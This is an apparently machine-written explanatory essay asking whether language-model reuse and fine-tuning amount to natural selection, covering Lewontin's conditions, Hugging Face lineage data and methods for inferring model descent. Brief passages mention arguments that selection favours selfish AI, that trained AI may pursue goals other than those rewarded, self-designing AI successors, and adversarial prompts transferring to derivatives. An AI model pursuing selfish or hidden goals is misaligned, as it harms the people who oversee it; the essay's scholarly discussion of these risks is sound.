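# Is AI development like evolution? Developer choice and reuse as selection on language models

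## Model reuse and the conditions for natural selection

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Most people who build on language models pick an existing model, copy it, change the copy, and release or sell the result. Other people then choose among the results. Populations of organisms change in a similar way when some members leave more offspring than others, so biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over whether the theory of natural selection applies to AI development. Some think language models already evolve. Others agree that the formal conditions for natural selection are met but think little follows from this, because people plan the changes and decide which models to copy.

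### How developers make and reuse a model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. In pre-training, the developer runs the network over a vast collection of text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable. Engineers call the rule for computing these shifts stochastic gradient descent. They score each prediction as −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct word. The score is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards zero. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* describes trillions of these small changes, after which the network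 can respond fluently to text that was not in its training data.

Pre-training produces a base model, which for practical purposes is a very large file of weights. Anyone who has this file and the much shorter program that runs it has the model. Most reuse happens because pre-training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing, while copying the file takes only disk space.

A base model continues text but doesn't necessarily answer questions well, so developers nearly always fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data such as example conversations, legal documents or code. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights instead of random ones, so most of the model's abilities usually survive. Other ways to adapt a model take less computation. A developer can leave the weights unchanged and train a small add-on (an adapter), store the weights at lower precision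 so that the model runs on a modest computer (quantization), or merge two models by averaging their weights. A model made from another model's weights in any of these ways is a derivative, and a base model and all its derivatives form a model family. In distillation, a developer instead trains one model on text that another model generated, which passes on behaviour without copying the weights.

Who can do all this depends on how the original developer releases the model. Some models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an interface that takes in text and returns text. Their customers cannot copy the model, though a determined customer can distil it by training another model on its answers.

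Developers of open-weight models mostly publish them on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload a model and record which earlier model it came from. Gilestro (2026) reports in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that the site had passed three million models by 2026, most of them fine-tunes, distillations or merges of a few base models. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot of the site with about 1.86 million entries and 3.02 million recorded links between parent and child models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which analyses the same site, counts only the relationships that uploaders chose to log, and many related models may have no recorded link. Models that companies offer only through an interface also have no public record of which models they came from, so the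 measured population leaves out many of the most-used models.

### Lewontin's conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard short statement of what natural selection requires. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, function or behaviour (variation).
2. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential fitness).
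3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to later generations (fitness is heritable).

Where all three hold, Lewontin argued, the population will change. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, and one of his own examples shows why he did not need to. Two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster than the other. Suppose the fast strain divides every 20 minutes and the slow one every 30, and a flask starts with one cell of each. After five hours the flask holds 2¹⁵ = 32,768 fast cells and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 slow ones, and the fast strain's share has risen from half to 97 per cent. The calculation requires daughter cells to divide at their mother's rate, but it does not matter how they inherit that rate. Bacteria inherit it through genes, but the numbers would be the same if they inherited it through the chemistry of the cell wall.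 The strains also do not need to compete for food, and Lewontin was explicit that his argument does not require competition for something scarce.

The heredity principle requires offspring to tend to inherit their parents' reproductive advantage, which may not happen even when they inherit their parents' genes. Sometimes the individuals that reproduce best are those that carry two different versions of a gene. Their offspring do not all carry both versions, so the advantage does not reliably pass down. The population can then reach a balance in which individuals still vary and reproduce unequally, but the frequency of each version stays the same. The same could happen with models. If developers chose a model because of its high-profile launch, and its derivatives had no such launch, the derivatives would not inherit the parent's advantage.

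Lewontin reworded the principle in a 1985 passage, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith reproduces in *Evolution and Natural Selection*. In this version, heredity means that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and Lewontin calls the three conditions necessary as well as sufficient. Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) describes the 1970 version as perhaps the most cited, but writers on AI usually have resemblance in mind.

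### The basic argument

*Darwin's LLMs*, by Ben Turtel, applies the conditions for natural selection to large language models (LLMs). Models vary, both across separate lineages and among the many variants people have made by copying and modifying base models. Derivatives resemble their parents, since a plain copy is identical and a modified one keeps most of the parent's traits unless fine-tuning overwrites them. Developers also copy some models more than others, choosing by size, speed, capability and scores on standard tests. Downloads on Hugging Face range from none to millions per model. If these conditions suffice for natural selection, language models are already undergoing it.

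In a hypothetical example, a company publishes a base model, and two groups fine-tune it, one for programming and one for poetry. Five hundred developers build on the programming version and three on the poetry version. A year later, most of the model family descends from the programming version. If that version also happened to apologise too much, a large part of the family now does too, though nobody wanted it.

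Turtel considers the objection that models cannot evolve because they depend on people and hardware for every copy. He answers that viruses cannot reproduce without a host cell, yet they evolve faster than most cellular life. This is a good answer to the objection, but it leaves open whether selection works differently when the host has intentions. Most of the later dispute is about that question.

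Of the three premises, variation and heredity are easy to grant, at least for derivatives that start from a parent's weights. Download counts are weaker evidence for selection, because downloading a model to run it does not produce a new one. The number of derivatives is closer to Lewontin's offspring, but neither number shows which trait, if any, attracted the developers.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) gives an example of heredity and variation without visible selection. The experimenters worked with tiny language models that copy themselves, starting from a "genome" of computer code written by a leading commercial model. The copies inherited changes, which met two of Lewontin's conditions, but the simplest ancestor already copied itself too well for selection to show any improvement. To look for selection, the experimenters had to start a population from an ancestor that they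 had purposely made bad at copying itself exactly. Hugging Face offers no such experimental control, so researchers have to look for all three conditions in records of what developers did.

### Training one model and evolving a population

People often confuse Turtel's argument with a different one, which compares the training of a single model to evolution. In this training analogy, the weights change gradually to improve a score, much as a species changes gradually under pressure to survive. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher interviewed by Quanta Magazine, uses it to argue that researchers should study how a model's internal structures arose as well as how they work at the end of training, since some may be vestigial. Image-classifying networks, for instance, often develop single neurons that respond strongly to one class of picture, such as cats, but performance improved when researchers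 prevented such neurons from forming during training. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the training analogy to warn that a trained AI may end up wanting something other than what its training rewarded, just as humans invented contraception even though evolution selected them for reproduction.

In the population analogy, the individuals are whole trained models, and a generation passes when someone makes a new model from an old one.

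Lewontin's conditions for natural selection can literally hold in a population of models, where training is one source of variation. They do not hold in an ordinary training run, which contains a single network with no offspring or rivals. Such a run resembles evolution only loosely, in that both improve something in small steps. An objection to one analogy may therefore not apply to the other. Critics correctly point out that gradient descent calculates which change will help, while genetic mutation does not. This is a serious difference in the central mechanism when training itself is compared to evolution, but in the population analogy it concerns only the source of new variants, and Lewontin did not require variants to arise at random.

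In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) analyzes a single model on a fixed body of text separately from selection between models. For the single model, Dalla Riva proves that one with the lowest possible prediction error must distinguish two states of the world whenever the text continues differently in them, and may merge the rest. This theorem holds whether or not other models exist. Dalla Riva then explicitly assumes heredity, variation and selection among lineages of models, and shows that under these assumptions, selection between models can recover distinctions that the training text supports only weakly. The tests use very small networks, in which every quantity in the theorems can be inspected, trained on translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*.

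Other discussions mix these levels of selection. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry, a critic of the evolutionary view, quotes the engineer Eric Drexler as saying that selection in machine learning acts on parameters (weights), architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems facing pressure to survive. Selection on parameters happens during training. Engineers choose architectures and training procedures between projects, which is closer to selection in a population, though of designs rather than finished models. Drexler denies that whole models are also selected, but his statement doesn't settle that question, which Turtel's argument raises.

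### From Butler to the journals

The idea that machines form an evolving population is almost as old as Darwin's theory. On 13 June 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pen name Cellarius. Butler wrote that usefulness to man has played the part among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals. He traced the descent of watches from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and he called the little knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe a rudimentary organ, because it had once been broad and flat so that the hot pipe could stand on a table. He thought such leftovers were rarer in machines than in animals because human selection acts more promptly than natural selection. He also noted that machines depend entirely on people to reproduce. The letter is at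 least half a joke, and it ends with a call to destroy every machine, but its points about human selection and human control of reproduction are still central to the dispute.

Butler had no general theory of selection to draw on. The biologist Richard Dawkins supplied one in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where he argued that anything people or nature copy can evolve, and coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that spreads by imitation. Blackmore's *Gene and Meme* explains the principle, which Dawkins called universal Darwinism, that evolution is inevitable wherever copying comes with variation and selection. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took the same view in *Memes and the Exploitation of Imagination* (1990), where he lists three conditions much like Lewontin's and points out that they include nothing about organic molecules, nutrition or even life.

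The current debate about AI starts from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks restated Lewontin's conditions as variation, retention and differential fitness, and concluded that competition would tend to produce selfish AI systems. He defined retention broadly enough to include models that copy or learn from earlier ones in any way, and even models trained from scratch, as long as their developers reuse successful architectures, data or training environments.

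In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but hold that it resembles domestication more than evolution in the wild. Soon after, in September 2025, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg made the more speculative suggestion that humans and AI might one day function as a single evolutionary individual, much as two microbes once fused into the ancestor of complex cells. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology summarises their idea in *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. In April 2026, *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment.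 Boudry answered in PNAS that today's systems are domesticated, and in July Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that the threat is too grave to wait for certainty. A few days later, Rana and Singh's *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) called the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful and asked for measurable thresholds, so that a regulator could tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need special controls.

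### What would make the analogy useful

Lewontin's conditions are so general that, on some readings, ideas, web browsers and pop songs meet them. What the evolutionary description adds is a separate question, and Dennett proposed a test for it when he wrote about memes. The ordinary view is that people accept an idea because they think it true or beautiful. A meme theorist's alternative explanation, that the idea spread because it was a good replicator, is always available but close to a tautology. Dennett thought meme theory would earn acceptance only if it helped to explain exceptions to the ordinary view, such as false or ugly ideas that spread anyway.

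The ordinary explanation of how language models develop is based on engineering and markets. Developers build on models that are capable, cheap, well documented and easy to obtain, and companies imitate what sells. If fitness just means the number of derivatives, then "the fitter model left more derivatives" is true by definition. The evolutionary analogy is useful only if it predicts or explains something that engineering and markets do not.

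Gilestro's work gives an idea of what passing would look like. When developers train each generation of models on the output of the one before, variety drains away and rare abilities go first, an effect that researchers call model collapse. Adding real data slows the loss, and people usually quote the amount as a percentage of the training set. Gilestro modelled the process with the mathematics of small populations, treating real data as immigrants. Let each generation train on n samples from its parent and m samples of real data, and let H be the probability that two randomly drawn items differ. Variety then settles at

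H = H\* · m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²),

where H\* is the variety of the real data. When m is much smaller than n, this is roughly H\* · 2m/(2m + 1), and n has dropped out. Ten real samples alongside 200 inherited ones preserve about 95 per cent of the variety. Ten alongside 20,000 also preserve about 95 per cent, although the real share has fallen from nearly 5 per cent to 0.05. So the count matters and the percentage does not, which is also what conservation biologists assume when they recommend one migrant per generation for an isolated population.

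In simulation, the formula was accurate to within half a per cent. Real networks followed it less closely. Real data reduced collapse in every network that Gilestro trained, but the benefit appeared more gradually, and an image network needed about 10 per cent real data where the formula predicted 5. Measuring overall variety can also miss the loss of rare items. If an item makes up one in ten thousand of the real data, each generation needs about ten thousand real samples to have even a 63 per cent chance of including it.

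That result concerns chance loss and immigration, not developers' choices, so it does not support the claim that those choices act as natural selection. A comparable success for selection would have to involve something like the invented case above, in which over-apologising spreads because it travels with a trait that developers chose. Dennett described a similar link among memes. Arthur Sullivan wrote a march that would suit any wedding, but nobody can use it because the tune reminds people of its title, "Behold the Lord High Executioner". Any engineer who knows that fine-tuning leaves most of a model intact could predict that derivatives will inherit some unwanted habits. An evolutionary account would have to predict more, such as how common such a habit will become across a model family, given how strongly developers favour the trait it travels with and how often fine-tuning removes it.

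## What counts as a parent, a copy and an inherited trait

Heredity in Lewontin's sense is a statistical relation, so it can be measured without knowing how inheritance works. Take a trait, such as how often a model apologises, measure it in many parents and their offspring, and compute

b = Cov(parent, offspring) / Var(parent),

which is the slope of the line that best predicts offspring from parents. It equals the correlation when parents and offspring vary equally. If parents that apologise 10 percentage points more than average have offspring that apologise 7 points more than average, b is 0.7. If b is zero, choosing some parents over others has no effect on the next generation's average.

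Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) came close to this measurement in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*. They studied 17,500 models in the family of Mistral-7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Only 300 had a known score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Guessing a model's score from its nearest scored relative gave an average error of 3.2 points, compared with 8.5 for a naive guess, and the guesses had a correlation of 0.86 with the true scores. Every model in the sample belongs to the same family, so the resemblance between close relatives goes beyond what the whole family shares.

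This is good evidence that relatives resemble each other, but weaker evidence that the weights cause the resemblance. The nearest relative may be a sibling, and a developer who releases several related models may train them all on the same data. To separate inheritance from upbringing, biologists raise young animals away from their parents. A similar test for models would be to fine-tune different parents on identical data and see whether the difference between them persists.

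The formula also requires us to know which model is the parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines model g as a descendant of model f if someone obtained g from f through lighter customisation, such as fine-tuning, quantization or a change of architecture. This definition covers most ways developers reuse models but leaves out two important ones, distillation and training a new release from scratch.

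### Routes of descent

The simplest way for a model to inherit traits is through exact copying. People download popular base models and upload them again unchanged, so the copies keep all the original weights and traits. Boudry and Friederich note that complex cells miscopy at most about one DNA base pair in ten billion per generation, and that natural selection needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. File copying is so accurate that it passes on traits with almost no variation.

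A quantized copy is nearly as faithful. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compares models by sampling the same positions in each weight file and computing the cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. A heavily compressed Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. But Horwitz and colleagues found that 99.4 per cent of quantized copies in the *Atlas* data had no recorded offspring, presumably because developers prefer to fine-tune the full-precision version.

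The most common kind of adapter, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds a correction BA to a weight matrix W, where B and A are long, thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. Full fine-tuning can change every weight but usually changes each one only slightly.

Merging gives a model more than one parent. Most methods come close to a weighted average,

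W = α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + …, with α₁ + α₂ + … = 1,

where the α's are the parents' shares. Bin Adil and Aamir can recover these shares from sampled weights. The parents usually descend from the same base model and are therefore almost identical, which makes a direct fit unreliable. Subtracting the base first leaves only what each parent learned in fine-tuning, and those changes are nearly unrelated to each other. For one merge with a published recipe, the method came within 0.011 of the true shares.

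Distillation passes on behaviour, but no weights, from an old model (the teacher) to a new one (the student). What the student picks up can be narrow. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), students acquired a planted marker only in the subject where the teacher had it.

The last case is the successor, a new model that a company trains from random weights with much of the same code, data and staff as its previous one. This counts as inheritance under Hendrycks's broad definition of retention, but not under the definition based on customising an existing model.

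### Merges, rivals and successors

To measure heredity in sexual species, biologists compare offspring with the average of both parents. We can do the same for a merged model, weighting the average by each parent's share. But equal shares don't guarantee equal resemblance. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, merged pairs of image models in equal parts and fine-tuned the results. The offspring of one pair had a cosine similarity of 0.976 to one parent's group and 0.192 to the other's. A search for only the closest relative would have missed a parent that contributed half of the merge.

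A model trained on a rival's outputs is harder to place. In November 2024 Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, and Alibaba followed with QwQ-32B in March. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, tested whether QwQ-32B had learned from R1. For each candidate teacher they computed

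score = ℓ(reference) − ℓ(student),

where ℓ is a model's average −log p on text that the teacher wrote, and the reference is an earlier model from the student's own line, here the Preview. A high score means that the student has become better at predicting that teacher. R1 came out well ahead of the other candidates.

The method depends on the comparison with an earlier model. When the researchers distilled 19 students themselves, the method identified the right teacher almost every time, while the students' raw predictions alone identified it for only 29 per cent of one teacher's students and for none of the other two teachers' students. The QwQ result is still only suggestive, because the method assumes a single teacher in the last stage of training and the candidate teachers may have learned from one another.

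If R1 did teach QwQ-32B, the transmission was horizontal, from outside the line of descent, whereas a fine-tune inherits vertically from its parent. Boudry and Friederich argue that as developers share improvements across lineages, the lineages mix and natural selection "loses traction". For example, suppose each new model keeps 70 per cent of its parent's difference from the average and takes the rest of its character from one teacher that everybody uses. After ten generations, less than 3 per cent (0.7¹⁰) of the original difference between two lineages remains, so choosing between them has little effect.

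Selection can continue even when models learn from unrelated models. Bacteria often take up genes from unrelated bacteria and still evolve by natural selection. If developers choose teacher models for their ability, an able teacher influences the next generation much as a parent with many offspring does, and its students should be counted among its offspring.

A successor trained from scratch doesn't inherit its predecessor's weights, so comparing the weights won't show what it did inherit. The 2024 paper by Horwitz and colleagues explains that separate training runs on the same data end with weights that are far apart if they start from different random weights. The two networks may do similar things, but with their neurons in a different order. A successor may well resemble its predecessor more than it resembles a rival's model, which would satisfy Lewontin's 1985 wording. In that case,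 people copied a recipe made up of data, code and know-how. It makes more sense to treat recipes as a second population, with companies' product lines as its lineages, than to count a successor and a fine-tune as the same kind of offspring.

### Replicators and vehicles

Dawkins had a different way of deciding what inherits from what. He called anything that gets copied a replicator, and the body that carries replicators and interacts with the world a vehicle. In animals, genes are the replicators. An organism dies and its particular combination of genes breaks up, but copies of a single gene can last for millions of years.

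Turtel applies this to AI and claims that the replicators are the specific traits and patterns of weights that make a model more likely to be copied, while the model is their vehicle. On this view, the units that spread through Hugging Face are smaller than a model, and many different models can carry the same one.

How well Turtel's account works depends on whether a model is copied, fine-tuned or merged. Copying a file exactly copies the whole model, so there is no need to look for a smaller unit. Fine-tuning fits the account better, because some patterns survive it while others disappear. Merging fits less well than it first seems to. A gene passes to a child intact or not at all, but an equal merge of two fine-tunes halves what is distinctive about each, and a second such merge leaves only a quarter. Some merging methods do keep or drop individual weight changes, which is closer to how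 genes behave.

Distillation is the main difficulty, because it can pass on a trait without passing on the pattern of weights. "The same pattern of weights" has a clear meaning only within a model family. Reordering a network's neurons changes the weight file without changing what the network does, and two separately trained networks have no common order. Fine-tuning mostly preserves the order, so patterns can be compared between a parent and its derivatives. Across families, only behaviour can be compared. Turtel's "traits and patterns of weights" therefore covers two different candidates for what is inherited, and he has not isolated an example of either and shown that it makes developers copy the models that carry it.

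Boudry and Friederich object more generally to explaining deliberate selection in terms of selfish replicators. One could say that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears. They write that this isn't strictly wrong but is gratuitous, since we already know the ears spread because people find them cute. Talk of selfish replicators helps when no one is doing the choosing. They allow that it also helps with culture that people copy without much thought, such as superstitions and catchy tunes, but they think today's AI is a case of deliberate choice.

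I think the objection succeeds for traits that developers look for. We can explain why good programming models have many derivatives without a replicator. The objection is weaker for traits that derivatives inherit without developers noticing. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that adversarial prompts optimised against a base model work better on its fine-tuned derivatives than prompts optimised against unrelated models. No developer chose that weakness, but the derivatives inherit it anyway. Tracking the trait separately from the model is useful in this case, though one can do that without calling the trait selfish.

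### Inferring descent from what models write

All of this requires knowing which models descend from which, and the records are poor. More than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Companies also dispute claims about their models' ancestry. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated pairs usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that it had built on Qwen. Researchers have therefore tried to infer descent from the models themselves.

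An early method borrowed directly from population genetics. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, let prompts stand for genes. Whatever a model writes next, cut to its first four characters, counts as an allele, meaning one of the variants that a gene can take. A model, which gives different continuations on different tries, plays the part of a whole population. The procedure runs as follows:

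1. Cut 128 lines of mathematics or code off partway through, and have each model continue each line 32 times.
2. For each model and prompt g, record the share P(a|g) of tries that gave continuation a.
3. Compute the similarity of every pair of models, S = Σ P₁(a|g)P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² · Σ P₂(a|g)²), summing over all prompts and continuations, and convert it to a distance, D = −log S.
4. Build a tree by neighbour joining. This standard method links two items that are close to each other and far from the rest, replaces them with a branching point, and repeats until everything is connected.

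Suppose a prompt has two possible continuations, and one model gives the first 80 per cent of the time while another gives it 60 per cent of the time. Then S = 0.56/√(0.68 × 0.52), or about 0.94, and D is about 0.06. If two models never give the same continuation, S is 0 and D is infinite.

Yax and colleagues ran this on 111 open models and 45 closed ones. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear clusters. OPT, Pythia and some of the Falcon models were mixed together even though they come from different organisations, probably because their developers all trained them on versions of the same web crawl. So the distance reflects shared data as well as descent. In a stricter test on five Mistral derivatives with known histories, the method recovered the true tree exactly from the mathematics prompts.

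PhyloLM is less suited to most current models because they are only available through chat interfaces. These wrap the prompt in extra text, so the first four characters of the output are mostly the opening of a reply. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reran the method on 30 current models and had to allow very long outputs, because reasoning models produce no visible text within the first few tokens (words or pieces of words).

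Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compare whole answers instead. They put 600 questions to each model and use a second network to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that "holiday" and "vacation" come out close together. They join the 600 lists into one very long list and multiply it by a random matrix to get a short one, the model's "DNA". The distance between two models is the straight-line distance between their short lists. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that multiplying by such a random matrix will, with high probability, roughly preserve the distances among a finite set of points.

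Wu and colleagues also prove that a small change in what a model does produces a small change in its DNA, a property they call inheritance. The proof is about the DNA measure, so whether fine-tuning makes only a small change in what a model does has to be tested by experiment. When they fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, its DNA had already moved by 0.69 after ten examples, but only by 0.80 after ten thousand.

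The method was tested on 83 documented pairs of relatives and 83 random pairs. A classifier trained on four-fifths of them classified 92 to 93 per cent of the rest correctly, depending on the network that encoded the answers, against 74 per cent for a classifier using PhyloLM distances. These results are good, but each trial tested only about 33 pairs. Questions made of random words worked just as well. Neighbour joining on 305 models produced a tree that roughly follows release dates from 2023 to 2025 and places Llama 3 after Llama 2. Meta pre-trained Llama 3 from scratch, so that branch shows inheritance of a recipe rather than of weights.

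### Finding the direction of descent

A distance is the same in both directions, so it can show that two models are related but not which came first. The 2024 method of Horwitz and colleagues, called MoTHer, finds the direction in the weights. It uses kurtosis,

k = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²,

where w is a weight and μ the average weight in its layer. Kurtosis is high when a few weights are extreme. Horwitz and colleagues found that it tends to rise during pre-training and fall during fine-tuning, so of two related fine-tuned models, the one with the lower kurtosis is probably the child. An algorithm then chooses the set of parent–child links that gives every model except the root one parent, at the lowest total cost in distance and wrong-way kurtosis.

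MoTHer got 94 per cent of the links right, including their direction, on 105 fully fine-tuned image models that the researchers had made for the test. On three families of models from Hugging Face, it got only 33, 19 and 51 per cent. One reason is that developers often fine-tune the same parent many times with slightly different settings, which can produce siblings closer to each other than to their parent. The *Atlas* work by Horwitz and colleagues raised the Hugging Face figures to between 79 and 85 per cent by adding rules about how people use the site. The most obvious rule is that a parent is uploaded before its child, which was true of 99.7 per cent of recorded pairs.

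Ogawa and colleagues recover the direction without seeing the weights, using only the probabilities that a model assigns to given text. Fine-tuning on a task makes the training examples for that task more probable, and the model's own descendants tend to inherit the increase. For a possible parent f and child m, let δ be the average gain in log-probability from f to m on one task. They compute δ for every task and score the pair as

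s = (largest δ) − max(second-largest δ, |smallest δ|).

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on mathematics, raising its mathematics score by 0.5, and then fine-tunes the result on translation, raising its translation score by 0.4. Only translation improves from the mathematics model to the translation model, so s = 0.4. Both scores improve from the base model to the translation model, so s = 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Translation gets worse from the translation model to the mathematics model, so s = −0.4. The translation model's true parent, the mathematics model, has the highest s, and an algorithm finds the tree with the highest total s.

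They tested the method on 25 trees of seven or nine models each. Using the original training examples, it found the right parent 74 per cent of the time, against 62 per cent for a method based on similar outputs. With fresh examples of the same tasks, the figures were 56 and 51 per cent. A simpler variant reached 84 per cent with the training examples but only 50 per cent without them. Much of what these methods detect is therefore a trace of particular training examples, which an outsider will often not have. The main tests also supplied the root, the full list of tasks and every model in the tree. Weights, where available, are much better evidence. A reference method that used distances between weights found every link, though not its direction.

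### Where the tree becomes a network

Biologists usually draw trees for living species whose common ancestors are extinct, but the ancestors of language models are often still in use. Mistral-7B, for example, is available on Hugging Face alongside models derived from it. Neighbour joining, a method for building such trees, places Mistral-7B at the tip of a branch, as if it were a cousin of those models, when it belongs at a fork as their ancestor.

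The root can also end up in the wrong place. When Yax and colleagues repeated their Mistral test with code prompts, they got the right tree shape but the wrong root, so they mostly draw trees without roots. Wu and colleagues put the root halfway along the longest path, which assumes that all lineages change at about the same speed. But they also conclude from their tree that Qwen and Gemma have changed faster than Llama, which, if true, makes that assumption doubtful.

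Merging and distillation cause a deeper problem because they can give a model two parents, which a tree doesn't allow. Horwitz and colleagues' *Atlas* instead uses a directed acyclic graph, a network of arrows without loops in which a model can have any number of parents. This handles merges well if their creators list the parents, and many do. Distillation is harder to trace because comparing weights can't reveal the teacher, and comparing outputs may reveal only the parent that supplied the starting weights. On Wu and colleagues' map, for example, Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs still lie close to other Qwen models. Rawat and colleagues' method could add some of the missing arrows, but it failed completely on real distilled models when it had only R1's final answers and not its reasoning, which many companies hide.

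Some researchers preserve the tree structure by keeping only one parent for each merged model. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) keeps the parent with the most downloads, to avoid counting the same merge several times. This is reasonable for counting lineages, but it would be a mistake in a study of selection, because crediting all of a merge's descendants to the parent that was already most popular makes popular models look fitter than they are.

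## Variation by design in fine-tuning lineages

Anyone who knows which model came from which can compare parent and child and see what changed. In living things, new traits come from mutation. Biologists call mutation random because a mutation is no more likely to happen when it would benefit the organism, although some DNA letters turn into others more often than the reverse. Directed variation is change that someone introduces because they expect it to help. For example, a developer may fine-tune a model on contracts to make it good with contracts, and this usually works.

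Random changes to a piece of engineering tend to break it. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, each tiny model writes out from memory a program of 1,791 bytes, which then builds the next model. Arend Hintze, who ran the project, took 20 copies from the model in each of three generations of one lineage. Seventeen of the 60 copies contained errors, and all 17 failed. In one, the line that should have saved the new model as "offspring.model" saved it as "ox.tering.model", so the next step could not find it. An error passed to later generations only when Hintze padded the program with 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer copies but does not run.

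Organisms tolerate mutation better than this program does, but only if the mutations are small. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a formula for the cost. Suppose that fitness falls away from a peak f\* in a bell curve of width s for each of d traits, and that every birth shifts each trait at random by a typical amount σ. In the long run the population multiplies in each generation by

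λ = f\* · (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2), where ν = σ²/s².

If σ is a tenth of s and there is only one trait, λ is about 5 per cent below the peak. With 100 such traits, λ falls to 0.7 per cent of the peak, because nearly every offspring is wrong in some respect.

Developers can make much larger changes at once than random mutation can, because they choose the design they are aiming for. Suppose a new design needs five changes and does nothing useful until all five are in place. If each arises independently by chance in one birth in a thousand, all five arise together once in 10¹⁵ births, but a developer who understands the design may be able to make them in an afternoon. Harris expects that AI systems that design their own successors could, in a single generation, produce ones that have little in common with their parents. Directed changes can still be mistakes. In Harris's model, where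 each program designs the next, a lineage can keep getting worse indefinitely unless further assumptions rule this out.

Lewontin's conditions can hold whether or not variation is directed, but direction affects how much of a population's improvement is due to selection. When variation is random, a population becomes better fitted to its surroundings because selection keeps the variants that happen to fit better. If developers choose their changes well, models can improve in every generation even when every model has the same number of derivatives, so that there is no selection among them.

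### The Hugging Face study

In the largest study of how models change from parent to child, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg collected the metadata of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. A model's metadata is a short structured record that can include its name, upload date, downloads, licence, languages, task and a tag naming its parent. The researchers also downloaded the model cards, where developers describe their models in prose. About 67 per cent of models had a card, and half of the cards were shorter than about 240 words.

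Linking each model to its recorded parent gives family trees of very different shapes. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 models. The base model has 18 children: 13 quantized copies and five fine-tunes. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, but the tree still reaches five generations. In other families, some lineages run to nearly 40 generations.

To measure family resemblance, Laufer and colleagues used only their 191,072 fine-tuning links. They left out merges so that every model would have a single parent, as in asexual reproduction. They also left out adapters and quantized copies, which rarely have offspring. Duan, Du and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tunes make up only about half of the recorded links on Hugging Face, while adapters make up a third, quantized copies a tenth and merges 4 per cent.

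The researchers treated the metadata as a model's DNA and compared models by the terms that appear in it. For each term k, a model's record gets the number

v(k) = (times k appears in the record) / (share of all records that contain k),

so that a rare term counts for more than a common one. The similarity of two records is the cosine similarity of these numbers, which is 1 if the two records use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they have no terms in common. The researchers repeated the analysis with plain term counts and with the number of single-character edits needed to turn one record into the other, and then ran all three measures on the model cards as well. The six versions agreed on the general pattern.

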